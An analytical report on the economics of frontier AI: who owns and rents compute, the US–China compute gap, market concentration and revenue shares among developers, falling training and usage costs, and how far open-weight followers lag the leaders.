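A list of chip owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest frontier developers. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

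The company that owns AI chips is not always the one using them, and SpaceX rents some of its chips to competitors of its own AI lab. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It also has a deal to rent capacity to Google, another competitor. The likely reason is that when a rival can earn more from a chip than its owner can, both gain if the rival rents it.

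Renting also spares a newcomer the up-front purchase that Cottier and colleagues put at $800 million for GPT-4. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, has a deal with SpaceX for $150 million of capacity a month. Renting does give newcomers a way in, but very few can afford $1.8 billion a year. Cloud companies also often want long commitments, so a renter must persuade somebody that it will still have money years from now. Five-year contracts are typical, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites.

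Companies that own their chips still have a clear cost advantage over those that rent. Google may get more than twice as much compute for its money as a developer renting from a cloud company. Renting makes owning chips less necessary for reaching the frontier, but renters have to raise more money for the same amount of compute.

### The gap between countries

The United Nations panel puts the American share of AI supercomputing at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. These figures nearly match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems. The panel's figures may well come from this dataset, so the two sources should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

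The gap also appears between individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, based on evidence including satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. The site needs nearly twice as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025.

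In August 2024, the largest site in the world was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is therefore a little over two years behind the record, which has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei's chip shortage begins with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these put Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, similarly finds that a hundredfold increase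 in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

Yet Horinger looks less inadequate when compared with Anthropic's disclosure. The site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, though they probably don't. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Even at half the efficiency of H100s, the run would take less than three months. The compute shortage is a greater constraint on the experiments before the final run and on serving hundreds of millions of users afterwards.

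China could also get more compute from abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations considers an export volume of three million Nvidia H200 chips for 2026, which would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger. Chinese firms can also already rent advanced chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that American rules put no customer caps on this remote access. Nobody has published a figure for how much Chinese developers use. China's 15% share counts only machines on its territory, so its developers may be training on a good deal more.

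## Market data: counts of developers, shares and prices

AI looks more competitive in most market data than in records of who has the compute to train frontier models. Market data show who sells models, at what price, and how long a leader stays ahead. The number of developers has grown several-fold since early 2024, and prices have fallen. Revenue is the main exception, since two companies receive most of what AI start-ups earn.

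### The OECD's economic frontier

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence Markets* (André and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "AI Economic Frontier", which the OECD has since extended to April 2026. For each month, the frontier consists of the cheapest language model a buyer can choose at each level of quality. Quality is a weighted index of a model's results on common benchmarks, and price is measured per token, a short piece of text. A model leaves the frontier when a rival is at least as good and costs less.

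Four invented models show how this works.

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10 | Yes: no model is better |
| B | 80 | $2 | Yes: no model this good is cheaper |
| C | 75 | $3 | No: B is better and cheaper |
| D | 40 | $0.10 | Yes: no model is cheaper |

D is on the frontier and C isn't, even though C is far more capable. Only A is there because it is the most capable model; the others are there because of their price. So the rise from two to eight developers on this frontier over three years doesn't mean that eight can match the best model, and some of them may never have trained anything close to it.

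The OECD's other count is looser still, because it includes any developer of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, however good or expensive the models are. It rose from 9 developers in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose faster, from 22 to 453, so the average developer went from two or three models to nearly ten. Much of the extra choice comes from existing developers offering more models.

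The OECD's price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period, or by about half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so a better model at an unchanged price counts as a price cut. Customers benefit, but the fall is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because costs were falling too and even a monopolist passes on some of a fall in costs.

### How many frontier developers there are

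The number of developers at the frontier depends on the cut-off. November 2024 is a convenient month to test this on because Korinek and Vipra's count of developers whose models had passed GPT-4 dates from then. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) traces which model held the top score on an index of eight benchmarks from October 2022 onwards. In the table, a developer is "within three months" if its best model is at least as good as the best model anyone had three months earlier.

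| Cut-off | Model to match | Who qualifies in November 2024 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI | 1 |
| Within three months | The best of August 2024, from Anthropic or Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | At least 3 |
| Within a year | The best of November 2023, GPT-4 | Developers that had passed GPT-4 | 16 |
| No cut-off | None | Developers on the marketplace OpenRouter, January 2025 | 43 |

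The second number is a minimum because the index traces only record-holders, and a developer could equal the record without ever holding it. The third combines two sources that may rank models differently. It is also high because GPT-4 held the record for about a year, which gave other developers time to pass it. When the record changes every few months, a year's delay covers more progress, so fewer developers may qualify.

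Still, the middle of the table shows change. In September 2023 no other developer had matched GPT-4, so OpenAI was alone at both of the stricter cut-offs. Fourteen months later, at least two other developers were also inside the three-month cut-off, although training had become more expensive. A count for late 2026 would need the date on which each developer matched each earlier record. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail by less than a year, which would put their developers inside the one-year cut-off but doesn't settle which developers are inside the three-month one.

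### Turnover among the leaders

Demirer and colleagues also look at what customers use. Their main data come from OpenRouter, which lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. They check many of the results against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The developer with the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just above 40% by midyear, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September. None of them was on the market in February.

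Some of this turnover was between models from the same developer, so it was less of a threat to the leaders. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took most of their usage from older versions. In programming, the top place passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, so Anthropic kept the lead throughout. Changes between developers matter more for concentration, and there were fewer of them.

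Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, where customers are mostly young technology firms and programming makes up nearly half of recent usage. By one estimate, OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's language-model use, and Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its shares as shares of the whole market. Customers in the Azure records were much steadier. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and at most of the others one model accounted for over 90% of usage.

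The counts of developers on OpenRouter are close to what Sutton's theory predicts, which is a few lasting leaders and a growing fringe. The total almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, but 75 of the 85 developed open models. The number with closed models stayed at ten from April to December. Eight months is a short period, though, and a closed model is not necessarily a frontier model.

### The fall in the concentration index

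*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of the market for language-model use, provides the most direct evidence of falling concentration. Du finds that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

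Since the index adds up squared shares, OpenAI's fall from 65% to 34% alone lowered it by 65² − 34², or 3,069 points. The index fell by only 2,472 points overall, so the other firms' shares must have added about 600. The market went from one dominant firm to several large ones, and the four largest together still had 81%, down from about 95%.

Du describes the result as moderate concentration, using 2,500 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The American competition agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and by that standard the market is highly concentrated.

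The market shares are a bigger problem. Du draws on list prices for 318 models, a database of how developers trained their models, and 62 historical prices, none of which show how much anyone sold. Du acknowledges estimating the shares from proxies because sales volumes were unavailable, but doesn't identify the proxies, so nobody can check the calculation. The direction is believable, given how far ahead OpenAI was in early 2023, but the figure of 2,086 deserves little weight.

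### Shares of revenue

Shares of usage can differ greatly from shares of revenue, because challengers often charge less. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a report for the German think tank cep, cites a study of OpenRouter by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80% of tokens and an average price six times that of open models. At those prices, closed models would take 96% of the spending (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 for open models). A developer with 13% of usage that charged a sixth of what everyone else did would earn about 2% of the revenue.

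Actual revenue figures are now available for the two largest independent developers because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, according to the amended filing as reported in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table's figures for earlier quarters come from Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the growth rate in Anthropic's filing, and, for OpenAI, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

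| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two | HHI for the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion | 26% | 6,100 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% | 5,400 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% | 5,300 |

Within a year the smaller company became the larger one, yet the index barely changed. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 had been $41 million (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*). The reversal is strong evidence that a leader can lose its place, but weak evidence that many firms can compete, because Anthropic was already one of the best-funded developers.

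The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its portion of some such sales.

These two firms are not the whole market, so the true index is lower than 5,300. For it to be as low as Du's 2,086, all other developers together would have had to sell at least $16 billion of model use in the third quarter, even if each were tiny. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by a quarter, to allow for the difference in accounting, reduces that to about $13 billion. Google is the developer most likely to have sold that much, but it sells its models inside so many other products that its share is hard to isolate. SpaceX, which owns xAI, earned $7.6 billion from AI in the quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Much of that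 came from leasing computers and from Cursor, a coding tool it acquired, so sales of its Grok models were well below that total.

A broad enough definition of the market would lower the index. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in an interview published as *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. That is more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI can have earned in those months. But the estimate includes spending on applications such as Cursor, whose makers often buy the underlying model from a frontier developer.

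Revenue among AI start-ups has become more concentrated. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports an analysis in which Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. That share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Even if the two companies split the 89% equally, the HHI for the group would be close to 4,000. The sample leaves out Google and Meta, the competitors best able to pay for frontier training with profits from their other businesses.

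So Du's result does not clearly hold for revenue. OpenAI has lost its dominance by either measure, but the money has gone mostly to one rival rather than to the dozens of new developers in the OECD's count.

### What customers have gained

For most of 2025, leading developers competed more on quality than on price. Demirer and colleagues find that closed models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that each new version launched at about the price of the last. The average price paid per token hardly changed, because customers kept switching to better models. Du similarly finds no clear downward trend in the prices of flagship models. This is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap drops out of the category.

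In 2026 the leaders started to undercut each other. OpenAI cut prices several times and won back software engineers, and Anthropic responded with its own cuts and discounts. Customers benefit, but investors are paying for part of the lower prices. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million after making its first operating profit the quarter before. If investors lose patience, prices may rise or a developer may leave the frontier.

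Many customers don't take the cheapest offer. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens had fallen back to 25% by December 2025. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers missed $24.8 billion in savings in 2025. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that benchmarks capture what customers want, and a firm may have good reasons to pay for reliability, support or data protection. But habit and the difficulty of switching also keep customers with their current provider. Küsters and Kullas point out that users cannot take their conversation history to another provider, so an assistant that has learned a customer's preferences becomes harder to leave.

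Because of this loyalty, a new developer that matches last year's frontier cheaply can still struggle to sell its model, which makes the next one harder to finance.

### The risks the OECD sees

Despite the turnover among models, the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. Most of them lie in the industries that developers depend on. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. Küsters and Kullas put the three companies' share at 63% in the second quarter of 2025. As in 2024, they consider computing power the most urgent concern, and they find that Nvidia's dominance has grown since then. Researchers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting a good deal of it.

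Vertical integration makes these bottlenecks a problem for rival developers, because an integrated company can favour its own model, for instance by bundling it with software that customers already pay for. The OECD warns that this can weaken competition even while model prices are falling. Expensive energy and tighter credit would put small firms at a further disadvantage, because large integrated firms can absorb both more easily. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

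Selective access is a newer risk. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models only to chosen companies, for cybersecurity reasons, and the OECD treats this as an example of early partnerships giving an undue advantage. The chosen companies can fix weaknesses in their software or build products before their competitors see the model. But a general release would also have given the model to attackers. Because the same restriction serves safety and limits competition, a competition authority that ordered wider access would be responsible for the resulting misuse.

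Küsters and Kullas are more optimistic about the market for the models themselves. In March 2024 they expected the winner to take most of it. By January 2026 they were much less concerned, although they thought the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities' best-known cases have concerned partnerships between developers and large technology companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after finding that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. That finding leaves open whether Microsoft's money and computing power gave OpenAI an advantage that other developers could not match.

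The US Federal Trade Commission opened a broader investigation into Microsoft under its former chair, Lina Khan. The investigation covers exclusive licences, data sharing with OpenAI and the bundling of office software with cloud services. The agency is also examining whether Microsoft scaled back its own AI research after the partnership began. If it did, the deal that gave OpenAI its compute may also have left the market with one fewer frontier developer. Küsters and Kullas expected regulators to scrutinise the new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in late 2025.

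Such investigations usually take three to five years. An authority that had opened a case in September 2025 because OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic would have found Anthropic ahead a year later. Küsters and Kullas therefore want the European Commission to assess AI markets every month and review large AI partnerships more quickly. The OECD also recommends continuous monitoring, along with easier access to data, compute and skills for smaller firms. It warns that acting early may hamper innovation, but that waiting may allow concentration that is hard to undo. The evidence so far supports early action more strongly for chips and cloud computing, where the leaders have kept their positions, than for models.

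## Measurements of the falling cost of a fixed capability

People often conflate the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given capability, the fall in the price of compute, and the fall in the price of using a model of that capability. The price of use can fall because of better training methods, cheaper chips or a price war, but only the first two help an organisation that wants to train its own model.

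*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) noted that gains from better algorithms and cheaper hardware multiply. If training a model to a fixed capability takes one-sixth as much compute each year, and the price of each unit of compute falls by a factor of 1.4, the training cost falls by a factor of 8.4 a year.

### Compute needed to reach a given capability

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to find a measure of capability that lasts. Models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and early models get nearly everything wrong on a new one, so no single test covers several years of progress. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

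score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

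The next step separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods and data:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*F* is the training compute in FLOP, *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of everything else. Estimating *k* requires models that differ only in compute. Meta trained several sizes of Llama with the same recipe in each of three generations, and the average *k* across those generations is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

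The result depends heavily on *k*, and estimates of *k* differ across the three Llama generations. The first generation implies a fivefold annual gain, the second a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues doubted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the central estimate would be a fourfold or fivefold annual gain.

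They did exclude distilled models, because a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used for its teacher. The sixfold figure is therefore closer to what developers achieve through their own training than to what they could achieve by distilling someone else's model.

### Rival estimates

Anson Ho, who led that study, has since given a higher figure, a personal best guess of tenfold a year, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which collects the available estimates. Ho's guess also covers post-training, which most of the estimates largely miss because developers publish so little about it. The collection includes an earlier study that Ho led, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and two studies from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Scher.

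| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median result | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The low figures come mostly from statistical models like the one above. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho concedes is a weakness. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low.

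Scher takes a simpler approach, choosing a narrow band of capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Because each band contains few models, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which compounds to a 244-million-fold improvement over a year.

A fast measured decline may partly reflect the inefficiency of the earlier models. One reader of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, objected that its result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them cheaply. A new entrant may well match an inefficiently trained model for a small fraction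 of its cost in the first year, but the savings from removing that inefficiency come only once. After that, costs fall at the slower rate at which the best methods improve.

Individual cases suggest rates towards the low end. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Both rates include the effect of cheaper chips. In a newer comparison, between GPT-3 and a small OpenAI model trained with the same compute, Epoch AI puts the annual gain from methods and data alone at two- to fivefold.

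Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but nobody should plan around it without also trying three and ten.

### The price of compute

Researchers usually measure the price of compute by how many operations per second a dollar of hardware buys. According to Pilz and colleagues, this number doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021 for machine learning chips, or grew 1.4-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a slightly lower rate of about 1.3-fold a year.

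These figures measure chip performance relative to purchase price, but most newcomers rent chips, and rents also depend on demand. Rents roughly doubled between late 2024 and Google's October 2026 deal with SpaceX, though the contracts differ in size and length. In a May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If rents rose by half in a year, a sixfold fall in the compute needed would reduce the cost only fourfold.

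### The price of using a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To estimate how much better methods contributed, the study looked only at open models, where competition should distort prices less, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. On one test of graduate-level science, it was 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

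Hardware accounts for a 1.3-fold fall in price and methods for a 3.2-fold fall, or a little over fourfold combined. The rest of the five- to tenfold fall presumably came from sellers accepting thinner margins, which does not lower the cost of training.

Even the low end is much faster than the decline in the OECD's price index, which halves each year, or in Du's figures, where prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Du's rates are probably slower because the tiers are price bands, so much of the improvement within each one shows up as higher quality at a similar price. Du's longest comparison shows a much faster decline, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is nearly fourfold a year, before adjusting for the later model's higher quality.

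Meanwhile, the price of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning on each question. So a new capability tends to be expensive at first and then become cheap. A company that waits for the price to fall doesn't have to train a model itself, but it is still a customer of the developer that did.

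### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Suppose a capability costs *C* dollars to train today and the cost falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*^*t*. An organisation with a fixed budget *B* can afford it once *C*/*r*^*t* = *B*. Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*r*)

With *C* = $1 billion and *B* = $20 million, *C*/*B* is 50. At *r* = 6, the wait is ln(50) ÷ ln(6), or 2.2 years. At *r* = 3, it is 3.6 years.

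| Budget, for a capability that costs $1 billion today | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| $20 million | 5.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the budget, doubling the budget from $20 million to $40 million at *r* = 6 brings the date forward by less than five months, whereas the uncertainty about *r* shifts it by years.

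Rising compute rents can lengthen the wait by lowering *r*, which has to combine improvements in methods with changes in the price of compute. The wait can also be longer if *C* is the price of the final run alone, because *B* must then exclude money spent on experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development compute is up to four times that of the final run. An organisation with a total of $20 million might therefore have only $5 million for the final run, which would extend the wait at *r* = 6 to three years.

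The formula gives the date when an organisation can afford today's capability. The frontier will have moved by then, so the formula can't be used to predict when the organisation will reach it.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment over time, and the performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance. In their example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the large investor has much more advanced capabilities.

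The equation from Ho and colleagues makes the argument exact. If a leader trains with *F*₁ FLOP and a follower with *F*₂, and both have the same methods, the difference in capability is

(*k* ln *F*₁ + *b*) − (*k* ln *F*₂ + *b*) = *k* ln(*F*₁/*F*₂)

The *b* cancels out, so better methods raise both developers equally and leave the gap unchanged, however fast the methods improve. With ten times the follower's compute, the leader is 0.39 units ahead, about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Tenfold differences in compute are common. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though this includes compute used for purposes other than training.

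In practice, leaders also increase their spending. The organisation with $20 million matches today's billion-dollar model after 2.2 years. If the frontier keeps advancing by 0.55 units a year, the leaders will have added 1.2 units by then, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Pilz and colleagues at first assume that all developers get the same improvements. Without that assumption, the leaders do even better. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but published almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. Better methods now spread partly through staff who change employers, so leaders may have a higher *b* as well as more compute. Open-weight releases reduce this advantage.

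A ceiling on useful performance would remove the leaders' advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is now worth almost nothing. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them, but the access effect still helps everyone else. The ceiling doesn't have to be technical; for example, a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a much stronger language model.

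General-purpose models will probably reach their ceiling in some uses before others. They may already be close to it in summarising emails, but they are probably far from it in finding software flaws. Even a slight advantage can stay valuable where customers or rivals compete head to head, as in financial trading or litigation. Bundling and habit can also keep customers with a leader that has lost its quality advantage.

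The data that Ho and colleagues had in late 2025 showed little sign of a general ceiling. Their best-fitting trend for frontier models steepened in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. For now, developers that can keep outspending the others have the advantage.

### Methods that help large runs more

The cancellation of *b* assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Such a method, called scale-dependent, widens the gap between large and small developers even if both adopt it on the same day.

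The main experimental evidence comes from another study led by Hans Gundlach, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to explain the 2024 estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an older design, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after adding published estimates for improvements the researchers could not test, the total was below 100-fold at small scale.

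Gundlach and colleagues traced the missing gains to a change in the models' basic design. Almost all leading language models are now transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017, whereas many earlier ones were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, so the saving grew about fourfold as compute rose thirtyfold. A later discovery about how to divide compute between model size and training data also helped large runs most. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the larger runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, 88% of it from these two changes when measured on a logarithmic scale.

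On this account, the apparently steady supply of new methods was largely developers scaling up a few old ones, so small developers gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, while chips improve 32-fold if they double every two years.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts these results into halving times. For developers whose training runs grew with the leaders', the compute needed for a given result halved about every seven months between 2017 and 2025. For those whose runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it halved about every 13 months. A fiftyfold fall takes 5.6 halvings, so the organisation with $20 million would wait 3.3 years at the first rate and 6.1 years at the second.

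Six years is surely too pessimistic for that organisation, however. At $2 per chip-hour, $20 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is comparable with the compute behind GPT-4 and some ten million times the scale at which the experiments stopped, about 10^18 FLOP. The organisation already gets most of what a transformer offers. Its prospects depend on whether the newest methods work much better at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^25. Projecting from the experiments to the frontier is, as Epoch AI points out, a heroic extrapolation.

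*Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older statistical study, by contrast found negligible changes in how steeply performance rises with scale. But compute and methods improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data, and the experiments deserve more weight on this question. Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated the effect. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the saving grows with scale.

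*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to use them. A small developer with a fixed amount of compute would then stop improving, and the waiting-time formula would give no date.

Some improvements help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became counterproductive for very large ones. Better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and synthetic data from a stronger model can be especially useful to a small developer. In an early case of distillation, a student model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Capabilities also rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch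 AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP fits that view. But good data is expensive for the developer that makes it first, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

Sources disagree about whether small developers can at least discover the important methods. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. A reply on LessWrong objects that the three largest advances in Josephson's analysis all began at tiny scale. Both could be right, since an idea that starts in a small experiment may show its full value only in a large one. In that case, a small developer that invented the idea would benefit less from it than a leading developer that read about it.

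How much all this slows a follower depends on how much less compute it trains with than the leaders. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for a company comparing its own models a year apart. In an invented example, a leader that triples its compute gets a 3.3-fold gain from the new year's methods, but would have got a 2.5-fold gain without the extra compute. The organisation with $20 million would wait 3.2 years if *r* were 3.3 and 4.3 years if it were 2.5. But that organisation trains at a fiftieth of the leaders' scale, not a third, so its added delay could be longer than the extra year in this example.

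## Measurements of how far fast followers lag

Judging by the fall in training costs, a small organisation may wait years to afford today's frontier capability, while companies that seriously try to keep up with the frontier wait months. Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for when a follower has caught up.

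Most measurements of the lag take the best follower's score, find when a leader's model first reached it, and count the time from then until the follower matched it. This gives the age of the capability that followers have reached, but not how long they will need to match today's best model, which nobody can know until they do.

### Four estimates from 2026

Epoch AI has used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale much as Ho and colleagues did, to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones and Chinese models behind American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that measures hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks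 take people.

| Estimate | What it compares | When the follower counts as level | Lag | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed | Best models on each day from January to May 2026 | The earlier closed model is not significantly better | 4 months | Too short |
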